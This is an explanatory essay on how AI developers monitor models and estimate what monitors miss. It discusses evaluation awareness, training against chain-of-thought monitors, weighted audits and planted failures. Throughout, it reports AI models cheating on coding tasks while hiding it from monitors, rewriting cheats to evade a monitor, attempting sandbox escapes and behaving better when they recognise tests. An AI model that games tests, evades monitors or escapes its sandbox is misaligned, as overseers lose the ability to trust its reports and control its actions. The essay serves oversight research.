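The chance of attacking exactly once approaches 37% as n grows. Anthropic concludes that even a model using the ideal rate would have about a 63% chance of either never attacking or attacking at least twice. A model with any other rate would be even less likely to attack exactly once.

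The 63% includes both single and repeated attacks. With many opportunities, the model never attacks in 37% of cases, attacks exactly once in 37%, and attacks at least twice in 26%. When it attacks at all, it therefore attacks only once 58% of the time. A higher attack rate could make repeated attacks more likely than a single one.

The next table shows how the result depends on the average number of attacks across all opportunities. The last two columns use the rough estimates of 66% and 1.4% for the pipeline's overall recall, and assume that the pipeline's misses are independent.

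| Average number of attacks | Exactly one attack, if there is any | At least one caught, with 66% recall | At least one caught, with 1.4% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 67% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 58% | 76% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 16% | 91% | 4.3% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 99.9% | 13% |

Anthropic's argument works well for a model that attacks often in the common agent software. If a model attacks very rarely, repetition adds almost nothing to the chance of catching it. Where monitoring samples only a small share of traffic, even ten attacks would usually go unnoticed.

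The Opus 4.7 incident shows that repeated failures are no easier to detect when nobody monitors the runs. The model attacked the same real company in four separate runs, and Anthropic learned of them only through its July search. Misses can also be correlated in monitored traffic, as the two deletions suggest. If a filter always removes a certain kind of flag, repeated failures of that kind don't become easier to catch.

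Anthropic also relies on one detection helping against other attacks, since staff can then search for similar ones, undo the damage and change the model or its safeguards. Catching a small share of attempts might therefore be enough. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being caught, independently of the others, an average of nine will succeed before one is caught. That could be acceptable if each inserts a bug that engineers can later remove, but much less so if each leaks data that nobody can recover.

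Anthropic acknowledges this limit in the April report. It excludes strategic sandbagging from the argument, along with attacks whose first success would discourage later ones, and states that offline monitoring is unsuitable for irreversible actions. Its August *Risk Report* separates reversible from irreversible threats, and Anthropic judges that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from both kinds inside the company.

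When a single action can do irreversible harm, catching later attacks doesn't make up for missing the first. How quickly a monitor flags an attack also matters. In the Mythos 5 incident, outside systems installed the malicious package within about an hour of its publication, so a flag the next day would not have prevented those installations.

Preventing such harm requires a blocking monitor that reads every relevant action. False alarms are more disruptive here than in offline review. A monitor that flagged 1% of harmless actions would interrupt a run of 1,000 such actions about ten times. Anthropic's new monitor has a narrower target, sandbox escapes. If it detects an escape attempt or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

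In April, by contrast, Anthropic had not tested its existing sandboxes and blocking monitors for internal agents against the six kinds of attack. It thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these defences.

### METR's assessment

In March 2026, a METR staff member tested part of Anthropic's monitoring system for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Anthropic fixed some of them and considered none as severe as those it already knew about. In October, METR published a similar test of OpenAI's internal monitoring with Redwood Research, which also found new vulnerabilities.

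In METR's October review of the August *Risk Report*, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's low risk rating mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the rating is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, it could stop being justified as the models improve, even if Anthropic's monitoring stays as good as it is now. Anthropic similarly warns in its April report that the standard of care behind its recent monitoring and security errors would be insufficient for more capable models.

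The review was fairly brief, and Anthropic could veto its publication or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, without altering the conclusions. METR started the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.

The evidence was also more than three months old when the review appeared on 20 October, because the August report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considers even the one-month delay before the original report long, given how quickly AI is changing. METR has an agreement with Anthropic for its later investigation of the four incidents. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

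## Systems that behave differently where they are measured

A sample of a system's activity represents the rest only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being measured. US air pollution monitoring did not meet this condition for years. An economist could show this because a satellite had observed the same air on days when the monitors were off.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

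The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the small particles in outdoor air. Areas that exceed the limits face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal highway money. Running a monitor every day costs about twice as much as running it every sixth day, so the EPA let many sites measure every sixth day. It published the measurement dates before each year began.

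*Unwatched Pollution* (Eric Zou, 2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013, using a NASA satellite that estimates particle levels from how much sunlight the particles scatter and absorb. Near 1,193 sites monitored every sixth day, particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored day.

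Zou then looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one. It was absent around sites that measured every day, and around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limit attached. At 490 sites that later closed, the gap was about 2.1% while they operated. It disappeared after they closed because pollution rose on what would have been measurement days and barely changed on the others. The gap therefore came from temporary cuts on monitored days.

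The gap was also largest when a county had the most to lose, exceeding 7% after months in which fine-particle readings had been above the annual limit. It was close to zero after clean months. Local governments seem to have played a part. They decide when to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, and were 10% more likely to issue one on a measurement day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so warnings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zou doubts that factories coordinated the cuts by themselves, because they don't usually have ready access to the previous month's readings.

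Even a modest gap can hide a violation. If a county's monitored days averaged 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre and the other days were 7% worse, the true average would be about 15.3, above the limit of 15 that applied at the time. Sites that measured every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant, although Zou did find a response at those far from any daily monitor. (Unpredictable sampling is another remedy, which the next section covers.)

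Measurements can also go missing when the results would be unfavorable. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose gaps were consistent with them.

### Recognition and selection

The cities could adjust because they knew the measurement dates. An AI model has no such schedule, but it may recognise a test from its contents and behave differently.

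A proxy score can also improve without the model recognising that it is being monitored. If developers repeatedly reward a model for output that a monitor doesn't flag, training favours whatever the monitor passes, including failures it can't detect.

Recognition and selection distort different quantities. When a model recognises a test, the tester may measure its behaviour there correctly, but

P(failure | test) ≠ P(failure | real use)

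Selection instead lowers the monitor's recall, P(flagged | failure), both in tests and in real use. More realistic tests therefore help against recognition but not selection.

### How often models recognise tests

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. They tested whether six models respect warnings, then looked for similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

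All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. One possible reason is that the models misjudged the test's purpose in many runs. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so some of the gap may have other causes.

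Models don't always mention that they recognise a test. Anthropic looked for unspoken recognition in Claude Mythos Preview with an activation verbaliser, which summarises a model's activations in ordinary language. In automated audits, after transcripts whose instructions or scenario openly mentioned testing were removed, about 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In one scenario, a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium on a darknet marketplace. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's summaries described a safety evaluation. Of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, only seven showed unspoken awareness.

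These figures also come from a proxy. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness as well, whose scores agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that such probes can respond to a prompt's format rather than to evaluation awareness. The true rate in the audits could be well above or below 7.6%.

Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that it rose in Chinese models from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, more often voiced suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did.

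Awareness of being evaluated may also be starting to affect models' behaviour more. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice describes taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding one sentence to tell them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from one task, and Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

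Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because the model can recognise a test without saying so. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it takes a situation to be real and in 1% when it recognises a test. It recognises 800 of 1,000 test runs as tests and says so in 400 of them. The tester sees 28 failures, or 2.8%. Discarding the 400 runs that mention the test raises the rate only to 4%, because the model also recognised the test in 400 of the remaining 600.

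The runs in which a model does not suspect a test may also come from different scenarios than the runs in which it does. An extreme scenario might both provoke misbehaviour and look artificial. To separate the effect of awareness from the effect of the scenario, researchers have to change the model's awareness and keep the scenario the same.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

One way to do this is to edit the activations while the model runs. Anthropic recorded the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview on pairs of prompts, one describing an agent that recognises it is being tested and the other an agent that doesn't. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction associated with awareness of being tested. During audits, the researchers pushed the model's activations away from that direction, about as hard as they could without making the output degenerate.

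They repeated this with a direction for being monitored and one for behaving differently when unobserved. As a control, they used unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, to check whether any edit would change the model's behaviour.

When its awareness of being tested was suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. It also became slightly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to deceive users, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

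An earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, gave a similar result. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested increased some kinds of misbehaviour, but left the model at least as aligned as its predecessors. Anthropic concluded that this awareness explained some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness of being tested did not increase self-preservation scores in either of the two models. This is weak evidence for one of them, a Llama model adapted by Nvidia, because only 0.8% of its answers contained words that suggested awareness before suppression. Steering the same model towards awareness raised that share to 5.2% and lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, so a model that recognised tests more often would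 probably have looked safer.

### How much awareness weakens an audit

In April 2026, Anthropic thought that a model's awareness of being tested only partly weakened its audits. Its *Alignment Risk Update* judged there to be a low risk that awareness had undermined the overall conclusions, mainly because of the evidence from employees' real work and partly because suppressing this awareness had changed so little. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour. The company has also suggested that a model that recognises a test may pay more attention to its ethical principles without trying to fool anyone.

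A harmless mechanism can still bias the result. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates might have depended partly on the model's awareness of being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

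The suppression results are also hard to interpret. If behaviour barely changes, the model may behave well regardless of whether it suspects a test, or the edit may have left most of its awareness intact. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows the second explanation is realistic. It studied a model that writes a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but editing its activations worked less well.

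Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that suppression would reliably detect misalignment that appears only when a model thinks a situation is real. Experiments by Hua and colleagues in 2025 provide some support for the method, but nobody has shown that it works in Anthropic's audits. Anthropic also did not use it in its most realistic audits, where the model used real tools on isolated computers. The reassuring result for Mythos Preview doesn't establish that suppression would detect hidden misalignment in a model that has it, because Mythos Preview may have none.

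By August, Anthropic was more cautious. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its *Risk Report*, considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company plans to keep basing its conclusions on several lines of argument rather than on behavioural tests alone.

The suppression experiments therefore support only the claim that awareness of being tested probably makes audits underestimate some ordinary misbehaviour by a moderate amount. They don't set an upper limit on how much misbehaviour a model could hide by deliberately behaving well in tests.

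### How training can select for hidden failures

Training can cause a model to recognise tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's internal features for fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training. But training can also make a proxy unreliable even if the model never recognises a test.

Suppose developers train a model on hard coding tasks. An honest attempt passes the automated tests half the time, and cheating always passes them. The model sometimes cheats openly, describing the cheat in its reasoning, and rarely cheats without mentioning it. A monitor reads the reasoning and flags 95% of open cheating, 5% of hidden cheating and no honest attempts. Each pass adds 1 point and each flag subtracts 1. On average, honest attempts score 0.5, open cheating scores 0.05 and hidden cheating scores 0.95.

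In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of run by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

| Round | Honest | Open cheating | Hidden cheating | Runs flagged | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 37% | 93% |
| 1 | 91% | 6% | 3% | 6% | 66% |
| 2 | 94% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 0.9% | 14% |
| 5 | 71% | Almost 0% | 29% | 1.5% | 5% |
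| 10 | 9% | Almost 0% | 91% | 4.6% | 5% |

At first the penalty reduces total cheating, from 40% to about 6% in two rounds. But hidden cheating keeps growing because it earns more than honest work. By round 5, fewer than 2% of runs are flagged, so a developer who watched only the flags would think the problem was almost solved.

Without the penalty, about 96% of runs would involve cheating by round 5, but the monitor would still catch 93% of it, so undetected cheating would make up about 7% of all runs. With the penalty, there is less cheating overall, but 28% of all runs involve cheating that the monitor misses.

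The outcome depends on the numbers chosen. If the monitor flagged 60% of hidden cheating, hidden cheating would earn 0.4 on average, less than honest work, and would die out. A penalty can therefore produce real honesty if the monitor detects enough of every kind of failure the model might try.

### What happened when developers penalised reasoning

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment on models that behave differently where they are measured, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, they trained a language model on coding tasks and used a monitor that read its chain of thought for signs of cheating. When they used the monitor's verdict in training, the model kept cheating but learned not to make it obvious in its reasoning, which made the reasoning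 a worse proxy for cheating.

Later results are more mixed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites a FAR.AI study which found that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion. The essay concludes from a few such results that training against detectors may be safe if they are strong and varied enough.

Developers can also put training pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the code that computes rewards in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved using graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and maths problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

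Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the final model, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, the test of hidden side tasks described earlier, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected while writing long reasoning in 3.8% of runs, up from about 0% for earlier models. Greater general ability could also explain that increase.

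In a more reassuring test, replacing the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase did not make its answers worse, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording. But this doesn't show that the reasoning includes everything that influenced an answer.

A model's reasoning can also come under pressure indirectly. Anthropic starts a new model's training with transcripts from earlier models, and the earliest of those models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcripts also passed through filters that had access to the reasoning.

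### Monitors kept out of training

A common precaution is to keep some monitors out of training. Anthropic, for example, doesn't train directly against its alignment audits or monitors. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, staff look for the cause and build a separate test that recreates the problem. They check possible fixes against that test, and train on a third set of material that resembles neither the test nor the original case.

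An internal Anthropic test shows why it matters to keep a monitor's feedback out of training. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of cheating to make them less conspicuous to a training monitor. A single rewrite never brought an example below the threshold for a severe alert, but repeated rewriting with feedback from the monitor did so for about 40% of the examples. Anthropic considers the repeated rewriting unrealistic because its models don't get the monitor's feedback in training.

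Keeping a monitor out of training may not be enough to keep it reliable, because what a model learns from one monitor can also affect others. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on coding tasks that it could pass by hard-coding the expected answer. They lowered its reward according to one monitor's suspicion score and tracked several other monitors that did not affect training. Some were language models of different strengths that read the output, with or without the reasoning, and two were probes.

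The researchers distinguished two kinds of damage. In the first, cheating gets lower suspicion scores but still scores higher than honest work, so a developer can restore recall by lowering the threshold. Suppose cheating scores around 0.9 and honest work around 0.1, with the threshold at 0.7. If cheating drops to around 0.5, the monitor misses it, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch it again without flagging honest work. In the second, the scores of cheating and honest work move closer together or overlap, so no threshold separates them well.

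Training against a probe made all the language model monitors worse at separating cheating from honest work, and training against a weak language model monitor made the probes worse, although the affected monitors had played no part in training. In one run against the weak monitor, the AUC of a strong held-out monitor fell from 0.996 to 0.810 because it rated honest solutions as more suspicious than before, while its ratings of cheating did not fall.

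The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so they must have failed because the text changed, not because the trained model stored information differently.

When trained against the strongest monitor, however, the model rarely learned to fool it, and most of the other monitors became better at detecting cheating. The experiment used only one small model and one kind of task, and the estimates for particular pairs of monitors are very uncertain. But it does show that a monitor's recall can fall even when that monitor is left out of the reward.

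### Should developers train against monitors?

Opponents argue that penalising detected failures also rewards undetected ones. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on its reasoning or on anything that interprets its internals, because they need those to find out when the model is misbehaving. John Wentworth objects even to training on judgments of the output, since this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

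Supporters reply that developers already train on proxies, since the usual methods reward answers that a person or an AI judge approves of, and approval is only a proxy for good behaviour. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's outputs but forbid training on its internals. He adds that some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify through internals. The essay favours using some proxies in training and reserving others for evaluation. It argues that current models are mostly well aligned, which suggests that training on proxies has worked so far.

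That argument has a weakness, because much of the evidence that current models are aligned comes from the same kinds of proxies. If training had made failures harder to detect, the models would look better aligned than they are.

A developer can also take a middle course between the two positions, using a detector to choose among a few finished models or to decide whether to restart a training run. This puts much less optimization pressure on the detector than using it in every training episode. Anthropic's approach of finding the cause of a problem is similar, though the company acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting training in response to an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it.

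One contributor to *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* complains that AI companies fine-tune on reasoning text without ever showing that monitoring still works in harder cases. According to this critic, OpenAI justifies this with the claim that its current techniques of this kind are limited in scope, not with a measurement.

A decisive experiment would need to identify failures without using any of the monitors. The impossible coding tasks described earlier could do this, because a model can pass them only by cheating. Researchers would train matched models with and without the penalty, then compare the true failure rate and the recall of held-out monitors. If the penalty lowered the failure rate and recall held steady, that would support training against monitors. If it lowered both the number of flags and recall, the opponents would be right about that monitor. Researchers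 would have to repeat the comparison on more capable models, which may find hidden strategies that smaller models never try.

In the Qwen experiment, monitors tended to degrade gradually, so a developer who checks them several times during a run can stop training before they become useless. But if the developer adjusts the training after each check until the held-out monitors appear to work again, they are no longer held out, because their results have guided the training.

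## Choosing what to sample and checking for misses

A developer who suspects that a monitor misses failures can measure somewhere else or examine the cases it passed. US drinking water regulators changed where lead is measured.

### From the first litre to the fifth

Much of the lead in American tap water comes from service lines, the pipes that connect buildings to the water main. For decades, federal rules required utilities to test the first litre from a tap after the water had stood for at least six hours. A pipe with an inside diameter of 16 mm holds about 0.2 litres per metre, so the first litre comes from the nearest 5 metres of pipe and the fifth from 20 to 25 metres away. If a lead service line starts 15 metres from the tap, first-litre tests would miss the water that had stood in the lead, however often the utility ran them.

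EPA's *Improving Lead Sampling to Better Protect Public Health* (2020) announced a switch to the fifth litre for homes with lead service lines. Michigan had already begun testing both the first and fifth litres and using the higher result. *Lessons from the first year of compliance sampling* (Betanzo, 2021) reports that among the state's water systems with lead service lines, the share above the action level of 15 parts per billion rose from 2% to 13%. Testing the fifth litre may not explain the whole increase, because the higher of two readings tends to exceed a single reading even if both litres come from the same pipe.

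No single litre suits every building, because the fifth litre can come from indoor pipes in a large house or from beyond the service line in a small one. Montana DEQ's *Tap Sampling Requirements* explains that the current federal rule requires utilities to take both the first and fifth litres at sites with lead service lines. According to the engineering firm CDM Smith, utilities must use the higher of the two results, and the new monitoring starts in 2028. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024) also lowers the action level to 10 parts per billion.

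The same rule gives most utilities ten years to replace their lead pipes. A utility trade group has challenged it in court, mainly over the replacement requirement. AP's *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026) reports that the EPA is defending the rule. The agency argues that older rules, which relied on monitoring and chemical treatment, failed to prevent widespread contamination. It issued guidance on finding and replacing the pipes in August 2026 (Willson, 2026, *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*). NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) dates the court hearing to 30 September. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

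An AI developer makes the same kind of change by checking whether a file still exists instead of reading the agent's report that it deleted the file.

### Auditing what a monitor passed

To estimate how many failures a monitor misses, auditors can read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 1,000, of which 200 contain failures. Auditors read 2,000 of the other 999,000 and find one failure. At that rate, the monitor missed about 500 failures, so its recall is about 200 out of 700, or 29%.

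But one failure is very little evidence. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 13 to 2,780, so recall could be from 7% to 94%. The next table shows results for larger audits that find failures at the same rate.

| Unflagged transcripts read | Failures found | Failures missed (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 13 to 2,780 | 7% to 94% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 240 to 920 | 18% to 45% |
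| 200,000 | 100 | 410 to 610 | 25% to 33% |

If the auditors had found no failures in 2,000 transcripts, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 1,500 missed failures and a recall as low as 12%. Even the smallest of these audits would take 40 weeks at the 50 or so transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week.

Auditors also make mistakes, and with rare failures their false positives do the most damage. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If p is the true rate, r the labeller's recall and f its false positive rate, then

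measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

In the example, p is 0.05%. An auditor who recognises 80% of failures but wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless transcripts would measure 0.14%, which implies about 1,400 missed failures instead of 500. Solving the equation for p corrects this:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction requires a precise estimate of f, which is hard to get when f is so small. With only a few apparent failures, it is easier to have a second person check each one.

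### Reading more of the suspicious cases

Auditors can find more failures for the same effort by sampling suspicious transcripts more heavily. In stratified sampling, they divide the transcripts into groups and choose a sampling rate for each. In importance sampling, the chance of selection can vary from one transcript to the next. Either way, they must correct for the uneven selection with inverse-probability weights:

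estimated number missed = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

The sum covers every transcript the auditors read. yᵢ is 1 if transcript i contains a failure and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is its probability of being sampled. A failure that had a 5% chance of being sampled therefore adds 1/0.05 = 20 to the sum.

Suppose a second model sorts the 999,000 unflagged transcripts into a suspicious group of 20,000 and a low-risk group of 979,000. Auditors read 1,000 from each and find 24 failures in the suspicious group and none in the low-risk group. They read one in 20 of the suspicious transcripts, so each failure they found counts as 20, giving an estimate of 480 missed failures. If the low-risk group contains almost no failures, recall is between 22% and 39%, compared with 7% to 94% from the same number of randomly chosen transcripts.

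Even if the audit finds no failures in 1,000 transcripts from the low-risk group, the whole group could still contain about 2,900, which would put recall near 6%. The audit has ruled out high recall, but ruling out very low recall requires either reading more transcripts from that group or having good reason to trust the second model's sorting.

Pinterest's system selects items in proportion to their view count times a risk score. In real use, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as selecting by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself. At that power, the sample rarely includes violations with low scores, and each one it does include has a very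 large weight.

### Weighted audits of AI judges

Researchers now use weighted samples to check the AI systems that grade other AI systems. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners that search transcripts for four kinds of benchmark flaw, such as answers a model can find without doing the task. For each benchmark, people aimed to check 25 transcripts a scanner had flagged and 25 it hadn't.

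The weights changed the results considerably. The reviewers confirmed that 20 transcripts had ambiguous answer formats, and a scanner using GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, or 70%. But the reviewers had read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, so each miss they found represented many others in the transcripts they hadn't read. After weighting to correct for this, recall was 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%.

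Recall ranged from 17% to 93% across the two scanner models and four kinds of flaw. The researchers wanted about 100 confirmed cases of each flaw for a usable estimate, but found no more than 62 of any one. The reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their judgments.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked three AI judges by having a reviewer audit ten transcripts per judge without seeing the judges' verdicts. Each set of ten contained four transcripts the judge had flagged, three it had passed and three borderline cases. The researchers weighted the results to represent all the transcripts, but they describe the check as a way to detect large errors in a judge, since ten transcripts can't give a precise miss rate.

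Ignoring the weights can also make a monitor look worse than it is. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited claims that an automated verifier had accepted. Experts read 89 randomly chosen claims and 11 that another AI judge had disputed. Disputed claims made up only 11 of every 300, so treating all 100 as one random sample would have overstated the miss rate about threefold.

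A small first audit can show which records to check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked AI labels on 350 LinkedIn records and found 62 misses and 8 false positives. After weighting, misses accounted for about 91% of the bias in the study's result, so the method recommended checking unflagged records next. With an additional labelling rule, misses accounted for only about half the bias, and the method recommended checking both flagged and unflagged records.

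### Importance sampling from a model's outputs

The same weighting can estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, edit a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the altered model and weight each harmful answer x by

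w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write that answer and q(x) is the probability that the altered model would. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to write an answer, the answer counts as one hundredth. The average weight, with harmless answers counting as zero, estimates the original model's rate.

The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that probability, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time, so the estimated rate would be zero. If it contained one, the estimate would be 1 in 500, or 20 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which uses a similar method, cites such large errors in either direction as a reason to avoid ordinary sampling.

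The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in some of the original model's behaviour. But if the alteration makes only one kind of harmful answer more common, the other kinds will remain rare in the sample. The method also relies on an AI judge, so harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise aren't counted.

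In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to turn harmful, judging by the model's activations. This method also depends on a useful warning signal in the unfinished answer.

### When the guiding score has the same blind spot

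A risk score is a poor guide to the failures a monitor misses if the score misses them too. In the example with two groups of unflagged transcripts, suppose that neither the monitor nor the second model can recognise 450 of the 500 missed failures. The second model puts the other 50 in the suspicious group, where auditors find two or three. The 450 are in the low-risk group, and a sample of 1,000 from that group has a 63% chance of including none of them. When that happens, the auditors estimate about 50 missed failures and a recall of 80%, but the true recall is 29%.

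In most of the remaining audits, the sample includes exactly one of the 450. That failure counts as 979, so the estimate is about twice the true number. The weighted estimate is correct on average over many audits, but a developer usually runs only one. Reading 2,000 transcripts chosen at random from both groups would give a 59% chance of finding at least one of the 450, compared with 37% for the stratified audit.

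*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) reports that a conventional money-laundering classifier misclassified 433 transactions that a language model classified correctly, and 410 of them were illicit. The classifier gave these 433 an average score of 0.13, far below its threshold of 0.80. It gave an average of 0.08 to a second group, almost all harmless, that it classified correctly and the language model did not. An auditor who sampled in proportion to the classifier's score would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely to select a given transaction from the first group as one from the second.

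As a precaution, auditors can reserve part of the audit for transcripts chosen entirely at random. They can also select transcripts using a score from a different measurement point. For example, they can use a probe's score to choose which transcripts people read after a text monitor has passed them. Every transcript also needs some chance of selection. If auditors never read transcripts below a certain score, no weighting can account for the failures there. Dobi and colleagues therefore add a small constant to each risk score.

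### Planting known failures

A developer can measure a monitor's recall by planting failures instead of searching for rare real ones. If the monitor flags 85 of 100 planted sabotaged code changes, its recall on those changes is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 91%. A random audit would have to find dozens of real failures to estimate recall as precisely.

The result applies to real failures only if they resemble the planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compared faults planted in data pipelines with ten real incidents. The two sets had no fault types in common (a total variation distance of 1.0, the maximum). Almost all the real faults were logic mistakes that produced no error message. AI models ranked in the same order on both sets, which suggests that planted faults can be useful for comparing detectors even when they are a poor guide to a detector's recall on real faults.

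Evaluators can make planted failures realistic by changing real records as little as possible. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) tests software that checks whether controllers and pilots follow procedures. Dangerous situations are rare in recordings, and nobody can create them in live traffic, so the researchers took real events and made one change to each, such as removing a required response or making it half a second late.

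Another risk is that a monitor may respond to the habits of the AI model that wrote the transcripts instead of the failure. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 model wrote everything except the initial real examples, so the researchers also tested other models as monitors to check whether the results depended on Gemma being both writer and monitor.

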